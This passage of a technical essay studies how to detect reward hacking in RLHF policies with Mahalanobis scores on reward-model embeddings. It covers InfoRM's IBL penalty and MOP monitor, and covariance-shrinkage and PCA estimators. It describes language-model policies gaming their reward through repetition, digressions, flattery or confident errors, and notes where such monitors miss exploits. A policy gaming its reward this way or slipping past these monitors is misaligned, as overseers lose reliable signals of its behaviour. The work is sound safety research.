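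Both options cause problems when many dimensions have collapsed. Without the noise, a collapsed dimension has almost no variance, so a tiny movement in it produces a large score. With the noise, each collapsed dimension adds a random amount, averaging 1, to every score. For example, suppose 20 of the 128 dimensions carry information and an exploitative response has moved by a squared distance of 30 within those 20. A 1% cut-off on the 20 dimensions flags 84% of such responses, but the same cut-off on all 128 flags only 29%. Developers could avoid both problems by removing the dimensions whose average K is near zero before estimating the covariance.

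### The penalty and the outlier measure

Miao and colleagues call their penalty on the square root of the score information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL). The mean and covariance come from SFT responses and stay fixed during training, so each penalty needs only one matrix product in 128 or 256 dimensions. The usual alternative is a KL penalty on the policy, which lowers the reward when the policy's probabilities for individual tokens differ from the SFT model's. IBL lets the policy change its wording as long as the latent vector stays close to those of SFT responses.

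Their outlier measure, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), uses the same distance. Developers sample responses from the SFT model and the current policy, encode both sets, and estimate the mean and covariance from the SFT set. They convert each policy response's score to a chi-squared p-value, as in the first section, and MOP is the share of p-values below 0.01. At a latent size of 256, that threshold corresponds to a score of about 312. If all the assumptions held, MOP would start at 1%.

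Two further steps, both in footnotes, change the covariance. The first is a locality-preserving mapping, which keeps neighbouring latent vectors close together. Miao and colleagues say it makes hacked responses easier to distinguish, but they do not give its form or the number of dimensions it returns. An invertible linear mapping would not change the scores, because the covariance transforms along with the data. The mapping can therefore affect the scores only if it discards dimensions or is nonlinear. If it discards dimensions, the degrees of freedom of the chi-squared distribution must equal the number that remain. If developers fit the mapping to SFT and policy responses together, the reference covariance changes whenever the policy does, and MOP values from different training steps are no longer on the same scale.

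The second step is the filter mentioned in the first section, which drops SFT responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid. Removing these responses shrinks the estimated covariance and raises every score. False alarms increase because the policy still produces the kinds of responses that the filter removed. The effect is small for Gaussian data in 128 dimensions, where a filter that keeps the central 95% lowers each variance by about 1.5% and raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.4%. It is larger when the data are not Gaussian, which is the case the filter is meant for. In the earlier mixture, half of the ordinary responses had covariance 1.2Σ and half 0.8Σ, and the chi-squared rule flagged 11% of them. Removing every reference response above the 168 cut-off and re-estimating the covariance lowers it by 5% and raises the false-alarm rate to about 18%.

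Miao and colleagues do not mention a ridge term or state the size of the reference set, so readers cannot calculate the dimension ratio. This matters because a chi-squared cut-off flags too many ordinary responses when the reference set is small. However, the policy is still the SFT model at the first step of reinforcement learning, so its MOP on fresh responses at that step is the actual false-alarm rate. Later values can be compared with this starting value, so the trend in MOP is more trustworthy than its absolute level.

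### Evidence from four language models

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained policies on prompts drawn equally from Anthropic's two preference datasets. They evaluated the policies on prompts from 15 datasets, including question answering, truthfulness and safety tests. GPT-4 labelled each response as hacked or normal based on the three symptoms described earlier. They report that hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones across all four models and 15 datasets.

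The test was broad enough that the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one model. However, the team shows the separation only in plots, without an AUROC or miss rate, so it is unclear how many hacked responses had ordinary scores. The labels also favour the method, because severe repetition and long digressions are strange on the surface and so are likely to have strange embeddings. If a policy learned to flatter the user or state errors confidently, GPT-4 would follow its instructions and label those responses normal, and the test would not show whether the distance detects them.

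The win rates cover more models than the Llama 2 results described earlier. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred InfoRM with IBL to InfoRM alone, then the percentage on which it preferred InfoRM alone. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
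| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 42.2 / 17.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 36.4 / 18.2 |

The penalty's lead is 15 to 26 points on the two safety datasets and 1 to 13 points on the other two. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to hacking that remains on safety prompts after InfoRM has removed it elsewhere. A further experiment supports this explanation. When they trained on two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which makes hacking rarer, the lead on harmlessness prompts fell to about 9 points.

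The pattern reverses in the comparison with the KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM with a KL penalty in 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%. On harmlessness prompts its lead was only 4 to 6 points. IBL seems to suppress hacking about as well as the KL penalty while reducing helpfulness less.

These results do not show how much of the gain comes from the covariance. The team compared Mahalanobis with Euclidean and cosine distance by plotting scores, and did not train a policy with a Euclidean penalty. A cruder distance with a retuned penalty strength might produce some of the same gain.

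The team's earlier measure, from *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), did not use a covariance. They grouped the policy's latent vectors into clusters and measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response. The cluster separation index (CSI) is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the size of its cluster. In one run, the index for a policy trained against a standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared in the latent space. The team found similar jumps on 16 datasets.

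Euclidean distance worked in 2024 and failed in 2025, but the two tests measured different things. CSI averages the responses in a cluster, which cancels much of their individual variation, and measures the distance from that average to the nearest SFT response. The later test measured the distance from each single response to the overall mean. CSI also depends on sample size, since its value grows with the number of policy responses, and adding SFT responses can reduce the distance to the nearest one but never increase it. CSI can show a sudden change during one run, but it cannot provide a threshold with a known false-alarm rate.

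On Llama 2 7B, stopping training when MOP indicated a problem also improved a policy trained against a standard reward model, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained in the same setup with a KL penalty. MOP was computed in InfoRM's latent space, even though the policy was optimising the standard model's reward. Developers could therefore keep their existing reward model and train a compressed one just for monitoring.

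### Outliers in other reward models

Miao and colleagues argue that the method works only in InfoRM's latent space. They base this on plots in which a standard reward model's outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. Their 2024 paper also describes the correlation as weak in models without a bottleneck.

The plots don't adequately support the claim because they show where responses lie but not their Mahalanobis scores in the standard model's space. In InfoRM's own space, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses and Euclidean distance did not, so a space can seem uninformative when the distance measure ignores covariance. A fair test of whether the standard model's outliers carry information would use a large SFT reference set and a well-estimated covariance.

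*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a reward model's internal vectors in another way. One policy searches for exploits in a frozen reward model, while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise them. The auditor reads the vector just before the scoring layer, according to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The design assumes that an ordinary reward model's embedding contains signs of exploitation that a trained detector can find. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, which needs only ordinary responses, this detector needs examples of exploits.

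The survey also covers CausalRM, which splits the latent space into factors that match human preferences and factors that capture confounders such as verbosity. This approach suggests that InfoRM could miss some reward hacking when used as a monitor. Its bottleneck is supposed to discard features that judges do not value, such as length. That protects InfoRM's own reward, but a policy that exploits another reward model through length might look ordinary in InfoRM's latent space. The plots show verbose responses far from the SFT cluster, though, which suggests that the bottleneck keeps some of these features. No independent replication of IBL or MOP seems to have appeared, so the evidence for both comes from the group that designed them.

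### The argument from pessimism

Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the penalty, which they describe as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning. The argument starts from a linear reward r = θᵀz, where z is the latent vector. Let θ̂ be the weights estimated from N preference pairs, and let D be the sum of δδᵀ over the pairs, where δ is the chosen vector minus the rejected one. A standard result bounds the error of the estimate:

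$$(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top D\,(\theta^*-\hat\theta) \le B,$$

where θ* is the true weight vector and B a constant. The lowest reward that any weights within this bound assign to z is

$$\hat\theta^\top z - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^\top D^{-1} z}.$$

The team then replaces D with twice the SFT covariance, up to the factor N. Finally, they subtract the SFT mean from z inside the square root to get the IBL penalty.

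Replacing D is the step that fails. As the first section showed, the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the average of δδᵀ is twice the within-prompt covariance, not twice the total covariance that IBL uses.

The error changes which movements the penalty discourages. Suppose that one latent direction has between-prompt variance 0.9 and within-prompt variance 0.1, and that a second direction has these values reversed. Both have a total variance of 1, so IBL penalises a unit move along either equally. Under the pessimistic argument with the correct matrix, the penalty is three times as large along the first direction, because the preference pairs hardly vary there and so provide little information about the reward weight.

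A small change repairs the derivation. For each prompt x, consider how much a response improves on the average SFT response to that prompt, whose latent vector is m(x). The policy cannot change m(x), so ranking responses by improvement leaves the best policy unchanged when the weights are known. The worst-case improvement is

$$\hat\theta^\top (z-m(x)) - \sqrt{\frac{B}{2N}}\,\sqrt{(z-m(x))^\top \Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(z-m(x))}.$$

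The repaired penalty uses a within-prompt covariance and a within-prompt centre. It does not need the assumption that the latent vectors average zero, which Miao and colleagues justify by the pull towards a standard Gaussian. It does require several SFT responses per prompt to estimate m(x).

The bottleneck might make the original approximation more accurate than it looks. A feature that depends only on the prompt cannot help predict which of two responses to that prompt a judge prefers, and the penalty K favours removing it. If between-prompt variation made up only a tenth of the total in every direction, the approximation would overstate the entries of D by about 11%, which a change in γ could correct. Sampling two SFT responses to each of several thousand prompts would measure that share, but the team does not report such a test.

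The equivalence is also loose in other ways. InfoRM's decoder is a neural network with more than one layer, so the reward is not linear in the latent vector. The argument assumes that the preference responses came from the SFT model, but the main experiments take preferences from Anthropic's datasets and fine-tune on ShareGPT. The derivation also takes the worst case for each response separately instead of for the policy's average, which makes the objective more pessimistic. For example, if a policy's responses were spread widely but evenly around zero, the worst case for the average would add no penalty, but IBL would penalise every response.

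None of this affects the measured win rates, but it does mean that they are the main support for IBL and that the theory gives no particular reason to prefer the total covariance to the within-prompt one.

### Preference pairs still shape the space

Unlabelled responses solve the covariance problem only after the encoder has been trained on preference pairs. For a language model of width 4,096 and a latent size of 128, the encoder's extra linear layer has 4,096 × 256 weights, about a million, because it outputs a centre and a noise level for each dimension. A thousand pairs give a thousand binary labels. The pretrained language model already provides much of the representation, but the encoder would learn what to keep and what to discard from few judgements. If it discards the direction that a later exploit uses, the score will miss that exploit however many SFT responses are available.

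The published experiments do not test InfoRM with few preference pairs. The real preference datasets were large, and the 2024 simulations by Miao and colleagues used roughly 20,000 examples, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In those simulations, mislabelling a quarter of the pairs badly destabilised training against a standard reward model, while the policy trained against InfoRM kept improving. This is encouraging evidence that InfoRM can handle noisy labels, but it is little evidence that it can handle a shortage of them.

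With only 1,000 task-specific pairs, developers could train the encoder on a large public preference set, then briefly on their own pairs. They could also apply the penalty K to unlabelled SFT responses, since computing it takes no preference labels. That would pull the reference distribution towards a standard Gaussian, though it could not teach the encoder which features judges care about. Either approach would need a test on held-out exploits, because a well-estimated covariance in the wrong 128 dimensions still gives stable, correctly calibrated scores for ordinary responses.

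## Position two: keep every direction and shrink the covariance

Some developers will want to keep all 4,096 entries of the embedding their reward model already computes, even if they have only the responses from a thousand or so preference pairs. They can still get a usable score if they accept a biased estimate of the covariance. The sample covariance S is unbiased, meaning that its average over many reference sets equals the true covariance, but its inverse is unstable. Averaging S with a simple matrix adds systematic error but removes much of the random error.

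### Linear shrinkage and the ridge term

Let m be the average eigenvalue of S, which equals the sum of its diagonal entries (the trace) divided by d. Linear shrinkage replaces S with

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, m I, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

This matrix has the same principal directions as S, but each eigenvalue λⱼ becomes (1 − α)λⱼ + αm, which moves it a fraction α of the way to the average m. In the earlier example with equal true variances and a dimension ratio of 0.5, the sample eigenvalues ran from 0.086 to 2.91, so the inverse weighted some directions 34 times as heavily as others. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 cuts that ratio to 15, and α = 0.5 cuts it to 3.6.

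Taking out the factor (1 − α) gives

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,(S + \kappa I), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha m}{1-\alpha}.$$

The matrix in brackets is S with a ridge term κ added to every eigenvalue. Each shrunk score therefore equals the ridge score divided by (1 − α), so the two methods rank responses identically. With m = 2 and α = 0.2, for example, κ is 0.5 and every shrunk score is 1.25 times the ridge score. Developers who switch between the two need to rescale only the threshold or the penalty strength. Zhang and colleagues add a ridge term of this kind, a multiple of the identity, to their matrix.

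At α = 0, the formula returns the sample covariance. At α = 1, it returns mI, and the score is the squared Euclidean distance divided by m. Euclidean distance failed to separate hacked responses in InfoRM's latent space. For α between 0 and 1, shrinkage reduces both the errors in the low-variance directions and their genuine influence on the score. The first section's two-dimensional example had eigenvalues of 4 and 0.04, and the point (1, −1) scored 50. With α = 0.1 it scores 8.4, which is below the chi-squared threshold of 9.2, so the rule no longer flags it. Mistakenly halving the small eigenvalue now raises the score from 8.4 to 9.1, compared with 50 to 100 without shrinkage.

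Shrinkage also closes the loophole in the pseudoinverse. A direction in which the reference set has no variance gets an estimated variance of αm, and therefore the largest weight, 1/(αm). The score then heavily penalizes a policy that moves its responses outside the space spanned by the reference set.

The ridge term also removes the peak in scores near n = d. The table assumes d = 4,096 and a true variance of 1 in every direction, so an exact covariance would give an average score of 4,096. The middle column repeats the earlier figures for the plain inverse, or the pseudoinverse when n is below d.

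| Reference responses | Average held-out score, no shrinkage | Average held-out score, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 323 | 31,300 |
| 2,000 | 1,907 | 22,700 |
| 4,000 | 167,000 | 11,900 |
| 5,000 | 22,700 | 9,500 |

The shrunk scores fall steadily as data accumulate, but all of them are too high. With 1,000 responses, about 3,100 directions have zero sample variance, and each gets a weight of 10 when the correct weight is 1. An α of 0.1 is much too small for this population, whose covariance equals the shrinkage target.

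### How Ledoit and Wolf choose the strength

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, give a formula for α that needs no tuning. They measure the error of an estimate by its squared Frobenius distance from Σ, which is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Let B be the expected error of S, and let A be the squared distance between Σ and mI. For a fixed m, the expected error of the weighted average is (1 − α)²B + α²A. Its minimum is at

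$$\alpha^* = \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

Shrinkage should be strong when S is inaccurate or when the true covariance is close to a multiple of the identity. The shrinkage weight α* also equals the share of S's expected error that shrinkage removes, so an α* of 0.3 means shrinkage cuts the expected error by 30%.

Both A and B depend on the unknown Σ, but the data supply good estimates when n and d are large. The procedure has five steps:

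1. Subtract the mean from every reference embedding to get x₁, …, xₙ, and compute S as the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ.
2. Compute m, the trace of S divided by d.
3. Compute D, the squared distance between S and mI, which estimates A + B.
4. Estimate B from how much the individual matrices differ from their average:

$$\hat B = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert x_i x_i^\top - S\rVert_F^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert x_i\rVert^4 - \mathrm{tr}(S^2)\right).$$

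5. Set α to B̂/D, or to 1 if that ratio is larger, and form (1 − α)S + αmI.

The second expression for B̂ needs only the lengths of the embeddings, so the code doesn't have to store n d by d matrices. The derivation assumes a known mean. When developers estimate the mean from the same data, Ledoit and Wolf (2020), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, advise replacing n with n − 1 throughout.

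For example, with four embeddings, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and a known mean of zero, S has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, m is 2.5, and D is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. Each embedding has a squared length of 5, so the average fourth power of the length is 25. The trace of S² is 17, which gives B̂ = (25 − 17)/4 = 2. The intensity is therefore 2/4.5 = 0.44. Shrinkage changes the eigenvalues from 4 and 1 to 3.33 and 1.67, and the equivalent ridge term is 2.

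Shrinkage changes the ranking even in this small example. Under S, the response (0, 2.5) scores 6.25 and (4, 0) scores 4. After shrinkage they score 3.75 and 4.8, so the second response now looks more unusual.

The formula assumes that examples are independent, but the two responses in a preference pair are not. For Gaussian data, if the share of variance between prompts, ρ, is the same in every direction, step 4 underestimates B by the factor 1 + ρ² from the first section, so α is too low. This can be corrected by averaging the two matrices xxᵀ within each pair, then applying the first form of step 4 to the pair averages, with the number of pairs in place of n.

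### Gaussian data, heavy tails and the diagonal target

The approximations behind the Ledoit–Wolf formula improve as n grows, and Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, looked for something better when n is very small. For Gaussian data, the best α has an exact formula in terms of the traces of Σ and Σ². They start from a guess at Σ, compute α, use it to update the guess, and repeat. The iteration converges to a closed form, the oracle-approximating shrinkage (OAS) estimator:

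$$\alpha_{\text{OAS}} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{(1-2/d)\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2) + \mathrm{tr}(S)^2}{(n+1-2/d)\left[\mathrm{tr}(S^2) - \mathrm{tr}(S)^2/d\right]}\right).$$

OAS uses only S, so it cannot adjust for data that are not Gaussian. In the four-point example the ratio is 25/18, so OAS sets α to 1 and returns a multiple of the identity. The Ledoit–Wolf value is 0.44. The average fourth power of length would be 59 for a Gaussian with covariance S, but it is 25 for the four points. OAS therefore greatly overestimates the noise in S.

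When data are heavy-tailed, OAS shrinks too little, which is the opposite error. *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions* (Lewis, 2026) simulated 120 correlated variables with 30 observations. On Gaussian data, Ledoit–Wolf and OAS both had an error of about 0.59, relative to the size of the true covariance. On data from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the error was 0.63 for Ledoit–Wolf, 1.19 for OAS and 2.18 for the sample covariance.

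Lewis corrects OAS by adding a term for the excess variance of the squared lengths. In the four-point example, the corrected formula gives 0.44, the same as Ledoit–Wolf. They match exactly because all four points have the same length, but the two formulas nearly agree in general. Their numerators differ only by the variance of the squared lengths divided by d, and the corrected OAS has a factor of n + 1 − 2/d in its denominator where Ledoit–Wolf has n. At the width of a reward model, developers can use Ledoit–Wolf instead of the corrected OAS.

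Lewis also tested the estimators on a task that requires the inverse covariance. He used a year of daily returns on 50 large US stocks to build portfolios with the smallest estimated variance, then measured their volatility over the following month. Annualised volatility was 13.97% with the sample covariance, 13.55% with OAS and 13.28% with Ledoit–Wolf. The dimension ratio was about 0.2, so this is a milder test than a reward model's embeddings would be.

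Another option is to shrink towards the diagonal of S, which keeps every coordinate's variance and multiplies the covariances between coordinates by (1 − α). This is equivalent to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, shrinking towards the identity, and then undoing the division. At α = 1 only the variances remain, and Talur and colleagues attribute this estimator to Van Ness. The diagonal target suits embeddings in which a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. Unlike the identity target, it depends on the choice of axes, so it helps little if the large variance lies along a direction that mixes all the coordinates.

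### When one strength has to serve every direction

The Frobenius error measures absolute differences, even though Mahalanobis scores depend on the relative error in each eigenvalue. If the true eigenvalues are 4 and 0.04, estimating the small one as 0.08 adds 0.0016 to the squared error and halves the scores along that direction. Estimating the large one as 4.4 adds 0.16, a hundred times as much, but lowers the scores along its direction by only 9%. An α that minimises the Frobenius error therefore depends mostly on the large eigenvalues.

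The effect on low-variance directions depends on how developers choose α. Suppose they fix it at 0.1, and 100 of 4,096 directions hold 90% of the variance. In units where m is 1, the other directions have an average variance of about 0.1, and the ridge term is 0.11. Two directions with true variances of 0.1 and 0.001 should have weights that differ by a factor of 100, but the ridge term reduces that factor to less than 2. The large eigenvalues raise m, which makes the ridge term large enough to nearly equalize the weights of the directions in which a reference set varies least.

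The estimated α can also be too small. Suppose a single direction holds half the total variance, the remaining 4,095 directions share the rest equally, and the reference set has 2,000 independent Gaussian responses. Again in units where m is 1, the large eigenvalue is 2,048 and the others are 0.5. The large eigenvalue puts Σ very far from mI, so A is huge and α* is only 0.0025. About 2,100 directions have zero sample variance, and shrinkage gives them an estimated variance of 0.0025, which is 200 times too small. Ordinary responses would then score above 400,000 on average, when the correct average is 4,096. If developers removed the dominant direction before shrinking, α* would be close to 1 and the scores would be nearly exact.

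Ledoit and Wolf (2012) note in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* that linear shrinkage hardly improves on the sample covariance when the true eigenvalues are dispersed or the ratio of dimension to sample size is small. *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013) similarly finds that the method works best when the eigenvalues are close together or the ratio is large. With few preference pairs, a reward model's embeddings may have both a large ratio and dispersed eigenvalues. Developers can compute α with and without the top few principal directions. A large difference means that those directions are setting the ridge term for all the others.

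### Correcting each eigenvalue separately

Nonlinear shrinkage also keeps the principal directions of S but gives each eigenvalue its own correction. Write uᵢ for the i-th sample direction. The ideal replacement for its eigenvalue is uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, the true variance along uᵢ, because ordinary held-out responses then contribute an average of exactly 1 along every direction. This quantity involves the unknown Σ, but when n and d are both large it can be approximated from the sample eigenvalues alone. For a dimension ratio c below 1, the replacement for an eigenvalue λ is

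$$d(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{\left[\pi c \lambda f(\lambda)\right]^2 + \left[1 - c - \pi c \lambda H(\lambda)\right]^2}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \frac1\pi\int \frac{f(t)}{t-\lambda}\,dt,$$

where f is the density of the sample eigenvalues. H, the Hilbert transform of f, is large and positive when many eigenvalues lie just above λ and large and negative when many lie just below. It fades with distance. In their 2020 paper, Ledoit and Wolf compare it to a local force of attraction, which pulls eigenvalues towards their neighbours.

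When all true variances equal 1, the formula recovers them. At c = 0.5, the lowest sample eigenvalue is 0.086, and f is zero there. The second bracket is 0.293, and its square is 0.086, so the corrected eigenvalue is 0.086/0.086 = 1. The same cancellation happens at every sample eigenvalue from there up to 2.91.

In the earlier example with one dominant direction, the large eigenvalue is too far from the others to affect them much, so the formula should bring the others back to about 0.5, whereas linear shrinkage left them almost uncorrected. The 2012 method required d below n and a slow numerical search. The 2020 version estimates f and H by smoothing the observed eigenvalues. It also works when d exceeds n, runs about 1,000 times faster, and can handle matrices of 10,000 dimensions or more, so a width of 4,096 is feasible.

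Nonlinear shrinkage also largely answers the objection that Ledoit–Wolf minimises the wrong error. The 2020 paper evaluates estimates by how well they find the linear combination of variables with the smallest variance, subject to a constraint. A Mahalanobis score solves the same problem, because 1/s(z) is the smallest variance of any linear combination of the coordinates that equals 1 at z − μ. Under this criterion, the ideal replacements for the sample eigenvalues are still the true variances uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, up to a common factor. This criterion and the Frobenius error therefore lead to the same estimator when each eigenvalue has its own correction, but they can lead to different values of α when a single α sets the shrinkage for all the eigenvalues.

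In their 2012 paper, Ledoit and Wolf recommend a different correction for people who need the inverse. They replace 1/λᵢ with uᵢᵀΣ⁻¹uᵢ, which gives the inverse closest to Σ⁻¹ in Frobenius distance and is generally larger than 1/(uᵢᵀΣuᵢ). This correction seems wrong for flagging. If the true variances are again 4 and 0.04, and the sample's low-variance direction is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, the true variance along the sample direction is 0.16. A weight of about 6.3 would then give ordinary responses an average contribution of 1, but the recommended weight of 24.3 gives them an average contribution of 3.9.

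The theory makes two assumptions that embeddings may not meet. The first is that the true variances stay bounded as d grows. A dominant direction violates this, so the correction to its eigenvalue is less certain. The second is that each embedding is a linear combination of independent variables. This fails when some prompts allow more varied answers than others, as in the mixture in the second section, because the coordinates' spreads then rise and fall together across prompts.

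### Tests on language-model embeddings

In 2023, Talur and colleagues tested shrinkage on a problem similar to flagging, in which a chatbot learns to recognise a set of user intents, such as setting an alarm, and must notice requests that belong to none of them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, on a few labelled examples per intent. Each request's score was its smallest Mahalanobis score relative to any intent's mean, with one covariance shared by all the intents.

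Their first experiment separates the effect of a poor covariance estimate from that of a poor model. On the ROSTD dataset, they fine-tuned the model on five examples per intent and then changed only the number of points used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC was 84.98% with 60 points and 98.92% with about 30,000. A model trained on the full dataset reached 99.8%, so most of the loss came from the covariance. The AUROC rose steeply up to about 400 points and then flattened, although a covariance estimated from 400 points in 768 dimensions still has no inverse.

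They then compared estimators using only the few labelled examples. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 20 repetitions. ROSTD-Coarse is a version of ROSTD with three broad intents.

| Dataset | Examples per intent | Points in the covariance | Sample covariance | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-Coarse | 5 | 15 | 71.39 | 94.94 | 94.93 | 94.79 |
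| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 76.63 | 90.23 | 90.23 | 90.46 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 85.13 | 94.39 | 94.33 | 93.87 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.84 | 94.76 | 94.42 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 96.05 | 96.00 | 95.73 |

Shrinkage improved results by 9 to 24 points when the covariance was estimated from 60 or fewer examples. On ROSTD, it closed about two-thirds of the gap in results between using 60 examples and using 30,000. The gain was only half a point at 750 examples and was gone at 1,500. It is surprising that the sample covariance did almost as well as the shrunk one at 750 examples, because the Gaussian calculation predicts that it does worst when n is close to d.

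Shrinkage still produces many false alarms despite the gains in AUROC. On SNIPS with five examples per intent, a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar requests also flagged 30% of ordinary ones under shrinkage, compared with 57% under the sample covariance.

The fixed α of 0.1 did as well as the Ledoit–Wolf estimate everywhere, and the differences between them were far smaller than the variation across repetitions. This is probably because the exact α hardly matters when n is tiny. With 25 points in 768 dimensions, the reference set has variance in at most 24 directions, with an average variance of 32m in each. At α = 0.1, a squared deviation outside those directions counts about 290 times as much as one inside them. The score is then nearly proportional to the squared distance from the space that the reference set spans, and changing α rescales the scores without changing their order much.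 The pseudoinverse does so badly here because it discards that distance. The study therefore shows that some shrinkage helps, but provides little evidence for any particular way of choosing its strength.

Keeping only the variances did slightly better than shrinkage on SNIPS and less than one point worse on the other datasets. Rippel and colleagues found that the correlations between coordinates mattered a great deal for image features. In one layer of an image classifier, the AUROC for detecting defects was 82.9% with Euclidean distance, 85.1% with variances only and 96.7% with the full covariance and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The intent study, with 15 to 60 examples, probably could not estimate the correlations well enough to benefit from them. At 1,000 preference pairs, a reward model's dimension ratio lies between those of the 60-point and 750-point rows, so the intent study supports using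 shrinkage but does not settle whether the correlations are worth keeping.

### Setting a threshold for shrunk scores

A shrunk score follows neither the chi-squared distribution nor the F distribution, so developers need to set the threshold from the scores of ordinary responses that were not used to estimate the covariance. The leave-one-out formula in the second section gives such scores without extra data. It holds unchanged for ridge scores with a fixed κ if the ridge term is allowed to grow by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − 2) when a response leaves the reference set, a negligible change for any reasonable n. It also works when d exceeds n, where the version without a ridge term divides by zero. With preference pairs, developers still need to remove both responses in a pair together.

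Developers can also use leave-one-out scores to choose α. For each candidate value, they add the average leave-one-out score to the logarithm of the determinant of the shrunk covariance, then choose the value with the smallest total. This is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of held-out responses under a Gaussian. The average score rises when the estimated variances are too small, and the log-determinant rises when they are too large. A proportional error in variance has the same effect in low-variance and high-variance directions, so the large eigenvalues do not dominate the choice as they do under the Frobenius error. One eigendecomposition of S is enough to evaluate every candidate. The criterion uses only ordinary responses, so it cannot show which α best detects reward hacking.

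## Position three: project onto the main directions and discard the rest

Shrinkage gives every direction a variance, even those in which the reference set has none. The weights for those directions then come from the shrinkage target, not from the data. Developers can instead leave them out by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, and computing the Mahalanobis score along those alone.

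There are two arguments for discarding the minor directions. First, the directions with the smallest sample eigenvalues get the largest weights in the score, but those eigenvalues have the largest relative errors. Second, even a perfectly estimated direction adds random variation to the score, which hides shifts in other directions, as collapsed dimensions can in InfoRM's latent space.

Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019) make the first argument precise in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*. They model each observation as a signal confined to a few directions plus white noise, which has the same variance σ² in every direction. The distance they want to estimate depends only on the signal, so pure-noise directions should have zero weight. The classical estimate subtracts σ² from each sample eigenvalue and inverts the positive results. When d is comparable to n, many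 noise eigenvalues land slightly above σ² by chance, and inverting the small remainders gives those directions very large weights. Their rule zeroes every sample eigenvalue up to σ²(1 + √(d/n))², the top of the range that noise alone produces, and corrects the larger ones for bias. They prove that, in the limit of large n and d, this rule has the smallest worst-case error of any rule that acts on the eigenvalues and zeroes that range.

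They also simulated noisy points on a curved surface in 100 dimensions. With a noise variance of 1 and a test point at the origin, the rule cut the average error by a factor of 24 when d/n was 0.1 and by a factor of about 9 when d/n was 1. When the noise variance was 4, d/n was 1 and the test point was different, the error fell by only a quarter.

The argument for discarding the low-variance directions assumes that they are noise. That assumption suits a measuring instrument better than a reward model, whose embedding is a fixed function of the text.

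### The projected score

1. Subtract the mean z̄ from every reference embedding.
2. Compute the principal directions u₁, u₂, … of the sample covariance and their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ….
3. Keep the first k.
4. For a new response, compute its deviation from z̄ along each kept direction, square it and divide by that direction's eigenvalue.
5. Add the k results.

$$s_k(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\left(u_j^\top (z-\bar z)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

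Keeping all directions (k = d) gives the ordinary score. When d ≥ n, keeping every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue gives the pseudoinverse score and all its faults, so the method helps only if k is well below n.

Computing time is not a strong reason to project at this width. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, timed the covariance step on a desktop processor. With 1,000 samples, it took 69 seconds in 10,000 dimensions and 6,555 seconds in 20,000.

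### How many directions to keep

The most common rule keeps the top k directions, with k just large enough for their eigenvalues to add up to a chosen share of the total variance, such as 95%. It is easy to apply, but it does not separate structure from sampling noise. Suppose the true variance is the same in all 4,096 directions and there are 1,000 independent reference responses. There is then no reason to prefer one direction over another, yet the rule keeps about 860 of the 999 available. The rule can also keep too few directions. If one direction holds 96% of the variance, the rule keeps only that one.

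Some researchers fix the number of main directions in advance. For a baseline that scores the discarded part of the embedding, *WDiscOOD* (2023) uses 1,000 directions when the embedding has more than 1,500 entries and 512 otherwise. An embedding with 4,096 entries would therefore need 1,000 directions, but 1,000 reference responses vary along at most 999.

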